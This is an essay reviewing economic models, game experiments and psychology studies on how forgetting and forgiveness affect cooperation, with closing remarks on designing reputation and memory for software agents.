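*Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) models a loan market in which all borrowers are alike, so lenders cannot use records to tell safe borrowers from risky ones. Records matter only because the threat of losing future loans can give borrowers a reason to repay. In each period, lenders meet borrowers they have not dealt with before. A lender decides whether to lend, and the borrower then decides whether to repay. Borrowers are sometimes unable to repay, so permanently excluding every defaulter would be wasteful.

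Suppose a borrower gets 1 point on average from a loan they mean to repay and 2.5 from one they mean to default on. They cannot repay one loan in ten, and they value each period at 90% of the one before. If lenders refuse a defaulter for three periods, borrowers with clean records prefer to repay, but two periods would not be enough.

Lenders who can see a borrower's entire history can keep refusing loans for all three periods of the punishment. They have good reason to refuse, because a borrower who received a loan during that time would face no extra penalty for defaulting on it, and so would default. Lenders need the whole history to apply this rule, because a default counts only if the borrower was entitled to the loan at the time. In this model, a verbatim log therefore helps lenders enforce a punishment that ends on schedule.

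Now suppose that the record is a three-period window, and that lenders plan to refuse anyone with a default in view. The plan unravels from the end:

1. Take a borrower who defaulted three periods ago. The default will be out of view next period whatever the borrower does now. If the borrower gets a loan and repays it, their record will be clean, and if they default, lenders will refuse them for three periods. A borrower with a clean record faces exactly the same choice and repays, so this one would too. A lender who can see the date therefore makes the loan, and the punishment shrinks to two periods.
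2. A borrower who defaulted two periods ago will now be able to borrow again next period. This borrower has the same reason to repay as one with a clean record, so lenders lend here as well, and the punishment shrinks to one period.
3. The same reasoning applies to a borrower who defaulted in the last period. No punishment is left, so borrowers have no reason to repay and lenders stop lending to anyone.

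With the payoffs above, lending ends after the first step, because two periods of refusal do not deter default. A smaller temptation to default only delays the collapse, and a longer window adds steps. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that the result holds in every equilibrium that survives small random changes in the players' payoffs. Each lender profits from trusting a nearly cleared defaulter, but together these lenders remove the threat that made borrowers repay.

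### Records that hide the date

Bhaskar and Thomas's remedy is a coarse record, which shows only whether the borrower defaulted in the last three periods. Borrowers know how long they must wait for a clean record, but lenders do not. The table shows what each borrower with a bad record would do if a lender unexpectedly offered a loan.

| Periods of refusal left, including this one | Gain from defaulting | Later loss from defaulting | Borrower's choice |
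|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.76 | Repay |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.11 | Default |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.53 | Default |

Borrowers who still have a long wait lose little by defaulting again and restarting it. In a stable market, the three groups are equally large, so only one in three borrowers with a bad record would try to repay. If a lender earns 1 from a borrower who means to repay, lending to borrowers with bad records loses money whenever the loss from one who means to default is more than 0.5. Lenders then refuse all of them, so the punishment lasts its full three periods.

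When loans are more profitable than that, lenders are again tempted to lend to people with bad records. Keeping defaults on the record for longer can solve this, but it can be very costly. *The Design of Credit Information Systems* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which four periods of refusal are enough to deter borrowers from defaulting, but the record has to cover 30 periods to deter lenders from lending to defaulters. Only a quarter of borrowers then have clean records at any time.

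A little forgiveness works much better. If lenders lend to 2.8% of the borrowers with bad records, a four-period record is enough, and about 70% of borrowers have clean records. Many of those who get these loans default again and restart their wait. The group with bad records therefore contains more people who are likely to default, so other lenders have less reason to lend to anyone in it.

Hiding dates makes it harder for the fixed partners in Hilbe and colleagues' model to resume cooperating together, but it helps in Bhaskar and Thomas's market because strangers would otherwise use the dates to choose the defaulters who are safest to trust.

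### What happened when credit bureaus deleted defaults

Deletion can work as these models describe only if lenders lose the information. Musto's 2004 study of American borrowers, which Elul and Gottardi summarize, suggests that they do. When bankruptcies left borrowers' files after ten years, people with few other problems on their record saw their credit scores rise by 19% and their credit card limits by $1,800. Those who obtained new credit were then more likely to default than people with similar scores who had not defaulted before.

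Dobbie and colleagues (2016) also found that credit scores jumped in the quarter when the bankruptcy disappeared from borrowers' records, equivalent to a 3-percentage-point fall in the estimated risk of default from 32%. Bhaskar and Thomas argue that borrowers' habits are unlikely to change suddenly on that date, so the jump probably reflects information the market has lost.

Musto took the later defaults as evidence that limits on credit records do harm. Elul and Gottardi reply that their model produces the same pattern even when the limits do good, since risky borrowers who get a second chance will sometimes fail again. Studies that follow people after their records clear cannot settle the disagreement, because the main harm from deletion comes earlier, when borrowers who have not yet defaulted decide how hard to try.

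*Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (Bos and Nakamura, 2012) uses a more informative source of evidence, a change in the retention period itself. It compares borrowers in Sweden under a longer and a shorter limit on bad information. A longer limit made people less likely to default, which fits the concern that forgetting weakens incentives. But under both limits, fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years of their records being cleared. Bos and Nakamura suggest that most of the people with cleared records were never especially risky, or that the clean record made them try harder. The repeat rate does not distinguish between these explanations, and only the second is the mechanism in Elul and Gottardi's model.

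The effect on lending is less clear. Bos and Nakamura report that longer retention increased both the need for credit and access to it. Elul and Gottardi, summarizing a 2013 version of the study, say that shortening the retention limit led to stricter standards for people with poor histories but more credit overall. Both could be true if most of the extra credit went to people whose records had just cleared.

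Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo also cite Liberman and colleagues (2017) as evidence that deleting records significantly affects the availability of credit. According to Elul and Gottardi, countries with time limits on records tend to have more private credit relative to the size of their economies, though these countries may differ in many other ways. The American and Swedish studies concern how long bad records last, and do not test whether good records should expire sooner or whether hiding the dates of defaults keeps lenders disciplined.

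### Which assumptions carry over to software agents

Software agents with different owners could consult a shared record of each other's conduct, much as lenders consult credit records, and some computer networks already use scores that give less weight to old behavior. Whether such agents face the lenders' problem depends on who controls them. An owner with many agents can program them all to give second chances, so it does not need to delete anything. If the agents belong to different owners and each considers only its next deal, no owner gains by giving second chances, and the operator of the record has to decide what to delete.

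Deletion is also harder to enforce. In Elul and Gottardi's model, lenders exist for a single period and learn about borrowers only from the bureau. The economists acknowledge that long-lived lenders would remember their own past borrowers, which would make a fresh start much harder. A software agent could also copy everyone's record before it expires, at almost no cost.

Coarse records have a similar weakness. An agent that checks a partner's record every day can note when a bad mark first appears and work out when it will expire. If enough agents do this, they can pick out the defaulters who are about to be cleared, and the punishment can unravel as before. The operator could make this harder by showing a partner's record only to an agent about to make a deal with that partner.

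Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo assume that quality changes, which suits software well because developers update their agents. The change often comes at a known moment, so the operator could start a new record with each version instead of waiting for the old one to expire. That would work only if owners could not get a clean record by releasing the same agent under a new version number. Free new accounts cause the same problem, because they let a seller discard a bad rating at once. Trade would then collapse in the example above, where it requires bad ratings to last at least half a month.

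The arguments of Elul and Gottardi and of Bhaskar and Thomas work only if the party with the record cares about future deals. An agent that considers only its current task doesn't care about future deals, although its owner may choose or adjust it with later business in mind. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's main result doesn't require this, since their sellers care only about the current sale.

Bhaskar and Thomas extend their results to a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, as when an agent pays in advance and then waits for the work. The extension does not cover the standard game, in which both players move simultaneously.

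## Experiments with people whose view of the past is limited

In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students in Beijing play a repeated game and showed them between zero and four past rounds. The students cooperated most when they could see two.

### A record of zero to four rounds

The students played the prisoner's dilemma for 150 rounds in groups of eight. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 3 and the partner nothing. After every round the players changed partners at random within the group, so a student met the same person about once in seven rounds. The students didn't know who they were facing. They saw only what the two of them had done in their last L meetings, with L fixed at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 for the whole session. This let Ma and colleagues set the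 length of people's memory without relying on how well anyone remembered.

Cooperation started at around 50% in every session. Without a record it fell to about 10%, while with a record of any length it dipped and then recovered to more than 50%. By far the largest gain came from having any record at all. In the second half of the game, cooperation was highest among students who saw two rounds, at about 60%. This was significantly higher than among those who saw none or four, but the evidence that two rounds are better than one or three is weaker.

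Between 70% and 80% of the students mostly followed a simple rule: cooperate if the partner had cooperated in at least half of the rounds on the screen. A longer record with no defections made them less likely to defect against the partner for a quick gain. But a defection on the record discouraged them from cooperating more than an extra cooperative move encouraged them, and a longer record had room for more defections.

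The result most relevant to forgiveness is that, when the visible record held only defections, students who saw one round returned to cooperation significantly more often than students who saw two, three or four. Part of this difference may come from the pairs themselves. A pair that usually cooperates can have a one-round record of defection after a single slip, but a pair with a four-round record has defected four times running, so its players had better reason to expect another defection. Hiding three of those four rounds from the same pair might not have made either player more forgiving.

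A short record did not prevent feuds. At every record length from one to four rounds, most pairs drifted towards pure cooperation or pure defection and seldom left it. In the pairs that kept defecting, each new defection replaced the one that had just dropped out of view.

### What the fitted formula implies

Ma and colleagues summarize the behavior of these conditional cooperators in a formula. If the partner cooperated in n of the L rounds shown, the probability of cooperating is

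P = (n/L)^(0.0969L) × (1 − 0.3001^L)

The first factor is the penalty for defections on the record. The second is the chance of not defecting opportunistically, which rises with L because people are more reluctant to spoil a longer run of cooperation. The table gives the probabilities for several records.

| Partner's record | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defections | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
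| One defection | 0 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Half the moves are defections | – | 0.80 | – | 0.76 |
| All defections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A record in which half the moves are defections reduces cooperation more at four rounds than at two, which is the effect Ma and colleagues emphasize. A single defection reduces cooperation less when more cooperative rounds surround it. Both effects follow from the same expression. When L is large and the partner has defected only k times, the first factor is close to e^(−0.0969k), so each defection lowers the chance of cooperation by about 9%, however many cooperative moves accompany it. On this account, a long record makes people less forgiving of a partner that defects at a steady rate, because the defections add up, but more forgiving of a partner that defected once.

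The formula is least reliable after an all-defection record, where forgiveness matters most. It puts the chance of cooperating there at zero for every L, but the students did sometimes return to cooperation. Ma and colleagues also chose the two constants to match the average cooperation rates of whole sessions rather than to fit individual choices. The resulting model peaks at two rounds, as the data do, but with the published constants it predicts about 75% cooperation there, compared with about 60% in the experiment.

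The experiment tested only zero to four rounds of history, so it also cannot show what a verbatim log would do. Cooperation fell somewhat between two rounds and four, and beyond that it might keep falling, level off or rise again. In the simulations by Horvath and colleagues, a longer memory of around 5 to 10 periods worked best. Extending the formula to L = 100 gives a 61% chance of cooperating with a partner that defected by mistake in five rounds, but this does not settle the matter, because the model built on the formula has a stable mix of strategies only up to L = 10. People shown a hundred moves would probably also form an overall impression instead of reading them one by one. Even a complete log in this experiment would have held only about 20 meetings with each partner. Researchers have since varied how much history language models see in the same way, with longer records.

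### What people forget, and what they keep

Outside such experiments, people have to rely on their own memories. In *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011) tested how well 216 people could remember each partner's last move, as tit-for-tat requires. The participants saw photographs of simulated partners who cooperated or defected at random, and earned money for recalling what each had done last time. They were wrong in 9.5% of trials with five partners, 22.5% with ten and 24% with fifteen. Since a guess is right half the time, people who remembered about half of the moves and guessed the rest would be wrong about 24% of the time. Simulated agents with comparable error rates could not sustain cooperation.

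People remember what kind of partner someone is much better than they remember a particular move. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* (2011), Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens had participants play ten games with each of 20 computer partners, some of which always defected while the others played tit-for-tat. After ten minutes, and again after about a week, participants said which partners they recognized and whether each was a cooperator or a defector. They recognized 98% of the faces after a week. When defectors made up a fifth of the partners, about nine in ten participants remembered them better than the cooperators, and a similar share remembered cooperators better when cooperators were the rare type.

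This differs from a fixed window or uniform decay because people forget the individual moves but keep a judgment of the partner, and they keep it best for whichever type stands out. In a mostly cooperative group, defectors stand out, so ordinary human forgetting would not give them a fresh start. The judgment also helped cooperation. Participants cooperated with the tit-for-tat partners 41% of the time in the first round and 71% in the tenth, and they resumed at 73% a week later. An agent with a ten-round window, by contrast, would have no record of a good partner after ten rounds with others.

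### Playing with a distracted mind

A poor memory can also change the rule a person follows. In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Milinski and Wedekind (1998) had students play the repeated game either without a break or with a turn at the card-matching game Memory after each round. Most of those who played without a break used "Pavlovian" strategies, which resemble win-stay lose-shift and take account of both players' moves. The rest used generous tit-for-tat, which needs only the partner's last move. A larger share of the distracted students used generous tit-for-tat.

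So a burden on memory limited how much of the past people could hold in mind. It also changed how some of them acted on the past, moving them towards a rule that forgives at random. Students who stuck with the more complex strategies despite the distraction did worse at Memory but better in the prisoner's dilemma. Win-stay lose-shift also forgives, so the move towards generous tit-for-tat does not by itself show that distraction made people more forgiving. It is also uncertain how common such strategies are, because Dal Bó and Pujals report that other researchers' experiments have found little evidence that people play win-stay lose-shift.

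The difficulty seems to be keeping the memory of past moves up to date. In *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma*, Soutschek and Schubert (2015) gave players a second task that required them either to hold items in mind or to keep replacing them. Only the task that involved replacing items impaired their use of strategies in the game. Software that appends each move to a log doesn't have this difficulty, so it need not face the human trade-off between playing well and remembering well.

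Later work does not suggest that a heavier mental load generally helps cooperation. In the British experiment by Rossetti and colleagues, playing two games at once lowered cooperation even when both games were with the same partner. Earlier theory had predicted more cooperation in that case, because a player can answer a defection in one game by defecting in both. But adding a second game changes more than the demands on memory, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of forgetting.

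### Falling back on a default

Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, asked what people do when they are unsure how a partner behaved last time. Their 83 participants in Japan each played 180 rounds, meeting one partner per round from a group of up to five. New partners joined from time to time, and after about a fifth of the rounds either side could end the relationship. The participants believed they were playing with other people in the room, but the partners were computer programs. Each program responded to how the participant had treated it and also had cooperative and uncooperative periods. The screen showed the partner's face but no record of earlier rounds.

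Participants cooperated in 57% of rounds and copied their partner's previous move in 70%. In larger groups they cooperated more and copied less. Larger groups might make people kinder, or people might forget what each partner had done, because more time passes between meetings, and then act on their general inclination.

To distinguish between the two explanations, Zajkowski and colleagues fitted six models. Each model had perfect, fading or no memory, either with or without a direct effect of group size. On a score where lower is better, fading memory alone did best, at 13,777. Adding the group-size effect raised the score to 13,788, and the better of the two models with perfect memory scored 14,296. These scores are strong evidence that old moves count for less, but much weaker evidence against a direct effect of group size.

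In the winning model, the memory of a partner's last move keeps 63.8% of its strength each round, so it loses half in about a round and a half. A remembered defection weighs about three and a half times as much as a remembered cooperation. The table uses the average fitted values and leaves out a separate, non-fading term for how cooperative the participant expects the partner to be.

| Memory of the partner's last move | Chance of cooperating if the partner cooperated | Chance of cooperating if the partner defected |
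|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 91% | 11% |
| One round old | 83% | 21% |
| Five rounds old | 59% | 47% |
| Gone | 53% | 53% |

Forgetting helps the partners who defected and hurts those who cooperated. If half of the partners cooperated last time, the two effects nearly cancel, and average cooperation rises only from 51% to 53%. If 80% cooperated, average cooperation falls from 75% to 53%, although including the omitted expectation would make the drop smaller.

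The most telling evidence came from the 23 participants who defected more often than they cooperated. They cooperated significantly less after a long gap, as they would if they fell back on their own inclination to defect as their memories faded. If old moves simply became easier to forgive, these people should also have cooperated more.

Zajkowski and colleagues inferred forgetting from the number of rounds since the last meeting rather than testing memory directly. They acknowledge that the gap itself could make people more lenient. Using brain scans, they linked their forgetting measure to regions involved in recognizing faces and recalling events, but they calculated the measure from the same gap, so the scans do not rule out that explanation.

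The fitted decay also looks too fast to be forgetting alone. It implies that people recalling a move from five rounds ago would be wrong about 45% of the time, whereas the Berlin participants with five partners were wrong less than 10% of the time. Those participants were paid to remember and had nothing else to do, which explains some of the difference. Some of the decay may instead reflect people choosing to give old moves less weight.

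The paper's discussion describes more cooperation after longer gaps, but in the regression across all participants, cooperation fell slightly as gaps lengthened. The support for a return to the default comes mainly from the model comparison and those 23 participants.

### When the default is good enough

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for when forgetting raises cooperation. Suppose that an agent cooperates with probability a if it remembers that the partner cooperated, d if it remembers that the partner defected, and m if it remembers nothing. If a share q of its partners cooperated last time, forgetting makes the agent more cooperative on average only if

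m > qa + (1 − q)d

The default must be more cooperative than what the agent would have done with its memory intact. A moderately cooperative default can therefore help among defectors but hurt among cooperators.

For two tit-for-tat players the default matters even more, because each one's lapses affect the other's next move. If no moves go wrong, their long-run cooperation rate equals m no matter how rarely they forget, so guessing by coin toss leads to 50%. Occasional mistaken moves alone would lower the rate to 50%, so when players make them, forgetting helps if m is above one half and hurts if it is below. Under harsher rules, forgetting can help at lower values of m. For example, it cannot reduce cooperation between two grim-trigger players who have both stopped cooperating.

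The two experiments give very different values for m. Zajkowski and colleagues' participants cooperated with 65% of new partners, about whom they had nothing to remember. In Ma and colleagues' sessions without a record, cooperation ended at about 10%. If 1% of moves go wrong and players forget 10% of the time, the long-run cooperation rate is 62% when m is 65% and 17% when m is 10%.

The setting probably explains much of this gap. Ma and colleagues' students knew that their partners saw no history either, so a defection could not hurt them at a later meeting. In the other experiment, a participant who defected against a newcomer could expect that partner to remember it and perhaps leave. People's default thus depends partly on what they think the other side will remember. Clearing one player's memory removes that player's grievances but leaves the player with a reason to behave well. Clearing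 both players' memories before every round also removes that reason, if both players know about it.

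## Psychological studies of forgiving and forgetting real wrongs

Unlike a defection in a laboratory game, which loses a player a few points, a partner's affair or a friend's betrayal can leave someone angry for months. Psychologists have asked whether this anger fades because the memory does. Forgiving might instead make it easier to forget, and there is some evidence that it does, but very little that forgetting leads to forgiving. People also forgive many wrongs that they remember clearly.

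Psychologists use "forgiveness" to mean a change in feelings and motives. The wronged person has less desire to take revenge on the offender or avoid them, and sometimes feels more goodwill toward them. In the games described so far, a player forgave by cooperating again, which a person can do while still resenting the partner.

### Suppressing the memory of a wrong

*Forgiving you is hard, but forgetting seems easy* (Noreen, Bierman and MacLeod, 2014) used the think/no-think method, which tests whether people can forget something on purpose. Participants learn a set of items, each paired with a cue word. They then see some of the cues many times, recalling the item for some and trying to keep it out of mind for others. Items whose cues do not appear at this stage serve as a baseline. At the end, participants try to recall everything. If they recall fewer of the suppressed items than of the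 baseline items, the suppression has worked.

Thirty students read 40 invented wrongs, such as infidelity, slander and theft, and said whether they would forgive each one. A week or two later they learned 24 of these wrongs, each with a cue word. They had forgiven half of the 24. They then saw 16 of the cue words 16 times each, summarizing the wrong when the word was green and avoiding any thought of it when the word was red.

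| What students did with the wrong | Forgiven wrongs recalled at the end | Unforgiven wrongs recalled at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled it repeatedly | 78% | 69% |
| Neither (baseline) | 61% | 63% |
| Suppressed it repeatedly | 38% | 62% |

Suppression lowered recall of forgiven wrongs by 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect. For unforgiven wrongs, the difference was a negligible 0.06. In the baseline row, students who made no effort to forget recalled forgiven and unforgiven wrongs about equally well. Forgiving a wrong did not make students forget it, though it may have helped them forget it when they tried.

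The students decided for themselves which wrongs to forgive, and the ones they forgave were milder, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale of seriousness, compared with 6.6 for the ones they didn't. Serious wrongs may be harder to forget, whether or not the victim has forgiven them.

Noreen and colleagues also tested whether forgetting leads to forgiving, by asking the students to judge all the wrongs again at the end. Suppressing a wrong had not significantly changed how hurtful it seemed or whether they would forgive it. This is only weak evidence that forgetting does not lead to forgiving, because the final questionnaire described each wrong in full, which reminded the students of the details they had forgotten. The statistics are also unclear, because Noreen and colleagues report a chi-square of 6.0 for the decisions to forgive as non-significant, but that value would normally be significant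 for a two-by-two comparison.

### Deciding to forgive and feeling forgiving

*Forgive and Forget* (Lichtenfeld, Buechner and colleagues, 2015) avoided the problem of severity by assigning forgiveness at random. The 42 participants, all women, read about a fellow student who had either left the group's work to others or taken credit for someone else's idea. They then saw 20 words describing the student, including ten that fitted the offence, such as "lazy" or "egoistic". For the next 45 seconds, one group practised emotional forgiveness by wishing the offender well and trying to feel empathy. Another practised decisional forgiveness by resolving not to retaliate and to treat the offender well. A control group thought about how they would react.

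The emotional group later recalled an average of 1.6 of the ten offence-related words, compared with 2.5 in each of the other groups. All three groups recalled about four words in total, and the difference was limited to words for the offender's bad traits. Lichtenfeld and colleagues conclude that emotional forgiveness weakens the judgment of the offender but leaves the memory of the offence intact. A simpler explanation is that wishing someone well turns attention away from unflattering words for a few minutes.

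Noreen and MacLeod (2020), in *Moving On or Deciding to Let Go*, gave similar instructions to 180 people who had read a story about a partner's affair, and measured feelings and intentions separately on scales from 8 to 40.

| Instruction | Forgiving feelings | Forgiving intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional forgiveness | 31.5 | 22.9 |
| Decisional forgiveness | 22.3 | 29.6 |
| No instruction to forgive | 23.1 | 23.8 |

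Each instruction raised only the score it was meant to raise. Compared with the control group, people who wished the offender well were no more inclined to treat the offender well, and people who resolved to behave better felt no warmer toward the offender. Participants may partly have reported what the instructions asked of them, but one kind of forgiveness can clearly increase without the other.

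The emotional group also felt that the affair was further in the past and tended to describe actions in more abstract terms. In two further experiments, one about wrongs that participants had really suffered, Noreen and MacLeod used directed forgetting, in which people study material and are then told to forget it. Emotional forgiveness again led to more forgetting than decisional forgiveness or none. This time people also forgot more of the material unrelated to the offence, a broader effect than Lichtenfeld and colleagues found.

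Noreen and MacLeod propose a cycle in which emotional forgiveness makes the wrong feel distant, distance makes its details easier to forget, and forgetting them makes it easier to forgive further. Their experiments, which varied forgiveness and measured distance and forgetting, support the first two steps. For the last step, Noreen and MacLeod rely on other research, including work by Gagnepain and colleagues (2017), who argue that suppressing an upsetting memory also dampens the emotion attached to it.

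The decisional group is the most relevant to artificial agents, because an agent can return to cooperation by deciding how to act, without having any particular feeling. People in this group forgot no more than people who had not forgiven at all. The experiments measured intentions rather than later behavior, but nothing in their results suggests that people must forget a wrong before deciding to treat the offender well.

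### Forgiven wrongs that stay vivid

Studies of people's own memories support the same conclusion. Fernández-Miranda, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *The Emotional Impact of Forgiveness on Autobiographical Memories of Past Wrongdoings*, compared two accounts of how forgiveness changes a memory. According to "episodic fading", the memory becomes less vivid and detailed as well as less painful, while according to "emotional fading", only the pain has to diminish. Across four studies with 1,479 participants, people remembered forgiven wrongs as less negative and less intense than unforgiven ones, but just as vividly and in as much detail.

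PsyPost's *Scientists shed light on how forgiveness does and doesn't reshape memories* reports that people's wish for revenge and their goodwill were strongly related to how they felt when they recalled the wrong, and not to how they remembered feeling at the time.

In *Memories of forgiven wrongs*, Fernández-Miranda, Faul and colleagues (2026) tested whether people had forgiven only the wrongs that never hurt them much. With another 1,007 participants, they found the same pattern for mild and severe wrongs, and for close and distant offenders. Participants also remembered forgiven and unforgiven wrongs as having been equally upsetting at the time. That makes it less likely that the forgiven ones were minor from the start, although people may misremember how they once felt.

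These results fit the baseline results of the think/no-think experiment, where students who had not tried to forget recalled forgiven and unforgiven wrongs equally well. Forgiveness may make a wrong easier to forget for people who try, but most people never try. The memory studies asked people to describe a wrong they had forgiven, so the data exclude wrongs that people had forgiven and completely forgotten. Because participants were not assigned to forgive, fading pain may also have led them to forgive, rather than the reverse.

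On average, the feelings attached to bad memories weaken faster than those attached to good ones. Hoehne and Zimprich (2025), in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*, call this pattern the fading affect bias. But Buzzo, Cardenas Egusquiza and Berntsen (2026), in *Guilt Endures While Anger Fades*, found that although bad feelings about wrongs people had suffered faded, bad feelings about wrongs they had committed were stronger at recall than at the time. If this holds generally, offenders still have a reason to make amends after their victims have calmed down.

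### Forgiving after an apology

A memory can also change by gaining information. In *Forgiveness Updates Interpersonal Memories to Be Less Negative* (Wu, Broom and colleagues, 2026), participants lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures that two strangers had supposedly chosen for them. Two thirds of the pictures were unpleasant. When the participants had earlier chosen pictures for someone else, they picked unpleasant ones only 36% of the time, so the strangers seemed to be treating them badly.

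One stranger then apologized, explaining that a boss had unfairly blamed them that day and they had taken it out on whoever would see the pictures. The other said they had just followed their instinct. The researchers asked participants to forgive the stranger who apologized and only to look again at the other's pictures. Participants rated the forgiven stranger's pictures as less negative, and still did so the next day.

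When forgiving had worked, brain activity on the second day resembled activity during forgiving, both in a region involved in thinking about other people's minds and in part of the hippocampus, which supports memory for events. Wu and colleagues call this "forgive and update", meaning that the victim adds the offender's explanation to the memory and keeps the rest. William Haseltine's summary of the study, *Forgive and Forget?*, reports that some participants instead felt worse the next day, and that their brain activity had moved away from the pattern seen during forgiving.

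The experiment cannot separate forgiving from hearing an apology, because participants forgave only the stranger who had apologized. The sample was also small, since 14 of the 37 people who completed the experiment suspected that the strangers were not real, leaving 23 for the main analysis. When Wu and colleagues added the suspicious participants back in, the result for the brain region involved in thinking about other minds weakened, and in one version of the analysis it was no longer significant.

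### How the wish for revenge falls with time

McCullough, Luna and colleagues (2010), in *On the Form and Function of Forgiving*, followed people from the first days after a real wrong. Their larger study covered 372 students, most of whom had been hurt by a boyfriend, girlfriend or friend within the previous week. The students repeatedly answered 18 questions about their wish for revenge, their wish to avoid the offender and their goodwill. The researchers combined the answers into one score, where lower means more forgiving and zero was the most forgiving score in the sample.

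The researchers tested several curves that psychologists use to describe forgetting. Of the simple ones with two adjustable numbers, a logarithmic curve fitted best:

score = 60.93 − 4.49 × ln(days since the wrong)

On this curve the score falls by about 3.1 points every time the number of days doubles, so it drops as much between days 1 and 2 as between days 30 and 60. After 91 days it has fallen by about 20 points, which divides the odds of choosing a given answer over the next milder one by 7.6. A second study of 125 students gave almost the same curve, with the odds divided by 6.8.

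Exponential decay, the usual form in software, fitted much worse. The table compares the fitted curve with an exponential curve that has the same scores at the start and on day 7.

| Days since the wrong | Logarithmic curve | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 61 |
| 7 | 52 | 52 |
| 30 | 46 | 29 |
| 91 | 41 | 6 |

If an agent's grievance decayed exponentially at the rate people soften in the first week, almost none of it would be left after three months. The typical student still had about two thirds of the original score at that point.

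A quadratic curve, which falls and then turns upward, fitted better than the logarithmic curve in both studies. McCullough and colleagues rejected it because it implies that people eventually become less and less forgiving, without limit. They attributed its good fit to having questioned the students so often in the first weeks. Their evidence for that explanation was clear in the larger study but marginal in the smaller one.

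The combined score also does not show which motives changed. *Forgiveness, Forbearance, and Time* (McCullough, Fincham and Tsang, 2003) tracked the motives separately in two smaller groups. The desire to take revenge on the offender or avoid them generally declined, but goodwill did not generally increase. People may therefore stop wanting to punish someone well before they want to deal with them again. The paper also distinguishes forgiveness from forbearance, which means not becoming vengeful in the first place. When generous tit-for-tat lets a defection pass without retaliating, it is closer to forbearance than to forgiveness.

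Time explains only part of the change, since individuals differed widely. Students forgave faster if they had been close to the offender or if the offender had apologized and made amends, and more slowly if they thought the offender had acted on purpose. In the smaller study, forgiveness was also linked to how much students still valued the relationship. This matches the theory of repeated games, in which restoring cooperation is worth more when players have more to gain from future dealings.

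The curve for forgiveness resembles the curve for forgetting, but McCullough and colleagues did not test what the students remembered, and the resemblance alone does not show that forgetting causes forgiveness. They describe a 2007 experiment by Wohl and McGrath that changed only how long ago a wrong seemed. Participants marked the wrong on a timeline, and the researchers altered the dates at its two ends to make the same event feel recent or remote. Participants who felt that more time had passed were more forgiving, although they had had no extra time to forget.

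### Going over the wrong again

Rumination, or returning to a wrong repeatedly in one's thoughts, may keep the feelings it caused from fading. Lichtenfeld and colleagues cite research in which people who ruminated about someone who had wronged them became more aggressive than people who were distracted. They suggest a vicious circle in which rumination strengthens the victim's view that the offender is to blame, which makes it harder to forgive, and so the victim keeps ruminating.

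They also describe a study by Rhoades and colleagues of reactions to the attacks of September 11, 2001. People who had forgiven the attackers, or had decided to try, reported fewer intrusive thoughts and less rumination than people who were unsure about forgiving or opposed to it. Nobody was assigned to forgive, so people who already had fewer of these thoughts may have found it easier to forgive.

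If rumination does delay forgiveness, then forgiveness depends on how often someone returns to a memory and in what state of mind, as well as on whether they still have it. The students in the think/no-think experiment recalled some wrongs 16 times without becoming noticeably less forgiving, but those wrongs were invented and the students only had to summarize them. Some memory systems for software agents may have a counterpart to rumination, because they strengthen a record each time an agent retrieves it.

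### Why forgetting a wrong is not forgiving it

Philosophers usually treat forgiving as something a person does for a reason, while forgetting may just happen. Jones and Tierney (2023), in *Forgetting to Un-Forgive*, start from Pamela Hieronymi's account, in which forgiving means giving up resentment while keeping three judgments: that the act was wrong, that one can expect better of the offender, and that the victim did not deserve such treatment. Someone who stops resenting a wrong because they forgot it no longer makes these judgments about it, and so has not forgiven it.

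Jones and Tierney go further and argue that forgetting can undo forgiveness. In their example, a doctoral student named Emma receives cruel comments on her work from a classmate, Olivia, who later apologizes. Emma forgives her but keeps ruminating about the comments, loses motivation and thinks of leaving the program. Jones and Tierney hold that Emma could justifiably withdraw her forgiveness by forgetting what Olivia did, to protect her own mental health. She would bear Olivia no ill will afterwards, but there would no longer be anything she had forgiven.

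Monique Wonderly, whose work they build on, has a narrower view of un-forgiving. In her view, a victim un-forgives by resenting the original wrong again or breaking off the relationship again, and must be fully aware of having forgiven before. Emma might do this if she overheard Olivia planning to undermine her again. Forgetting cannot count as un-forgiving on this view, because a person who has forgotten the wrong cannot knowingly take back their forgiveness.

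Another objection to Jones and Tierney is that people cannot forget at will. The think/no-think results partly answer it, since the students could suppress the wrongs they had forgiven, and only forgiven wrongs can be un-forgiven.

Wonderly's case shows why the distinction between forgiving and forgetting matters even for agents that have no resentment. Suppose one agent has forgiven a partner's defection and another has lost the record of it. Both cooperate, and the partner cannot tell them apart. If the partner defects again, the agent with the record can treat this as a repeated offence and reconsider its leniency, while the other has to treat it as a first offence.

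### Letting the weight fade while keeping the facts

Human forgiveness seems to depend more on how much an old wrong still hurts than on whether the victim can recall it. A designer who wanted an agent to forgive similarly would keep the complete log and give old defections less weight when the agent chooses its next move.

Keeping the facts lets an agent detect repeated defections that it would miss if they disappeared. Suppose a partner defects once every 50 rounds. Under exponential decay with d = 0.8, each defection loses more than 99.99% of its weight before the next, so the agent treats each as an isolated slip. An agent that also had the full log could see ten defections in 500 rounds. If honest mistakes happened only once in 500 rounds, it could conclude that the partner was defecting on purpose and stop forgiving.

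The students in McCullough and colleagues' studies forgave faster after an apology and amends. An agent could likewise reduce the weight of a defection once the partner had explained it or compensated for it, as well as when time had passed. Compensation would be the safer signal, because a program can apologize without giving anything up.

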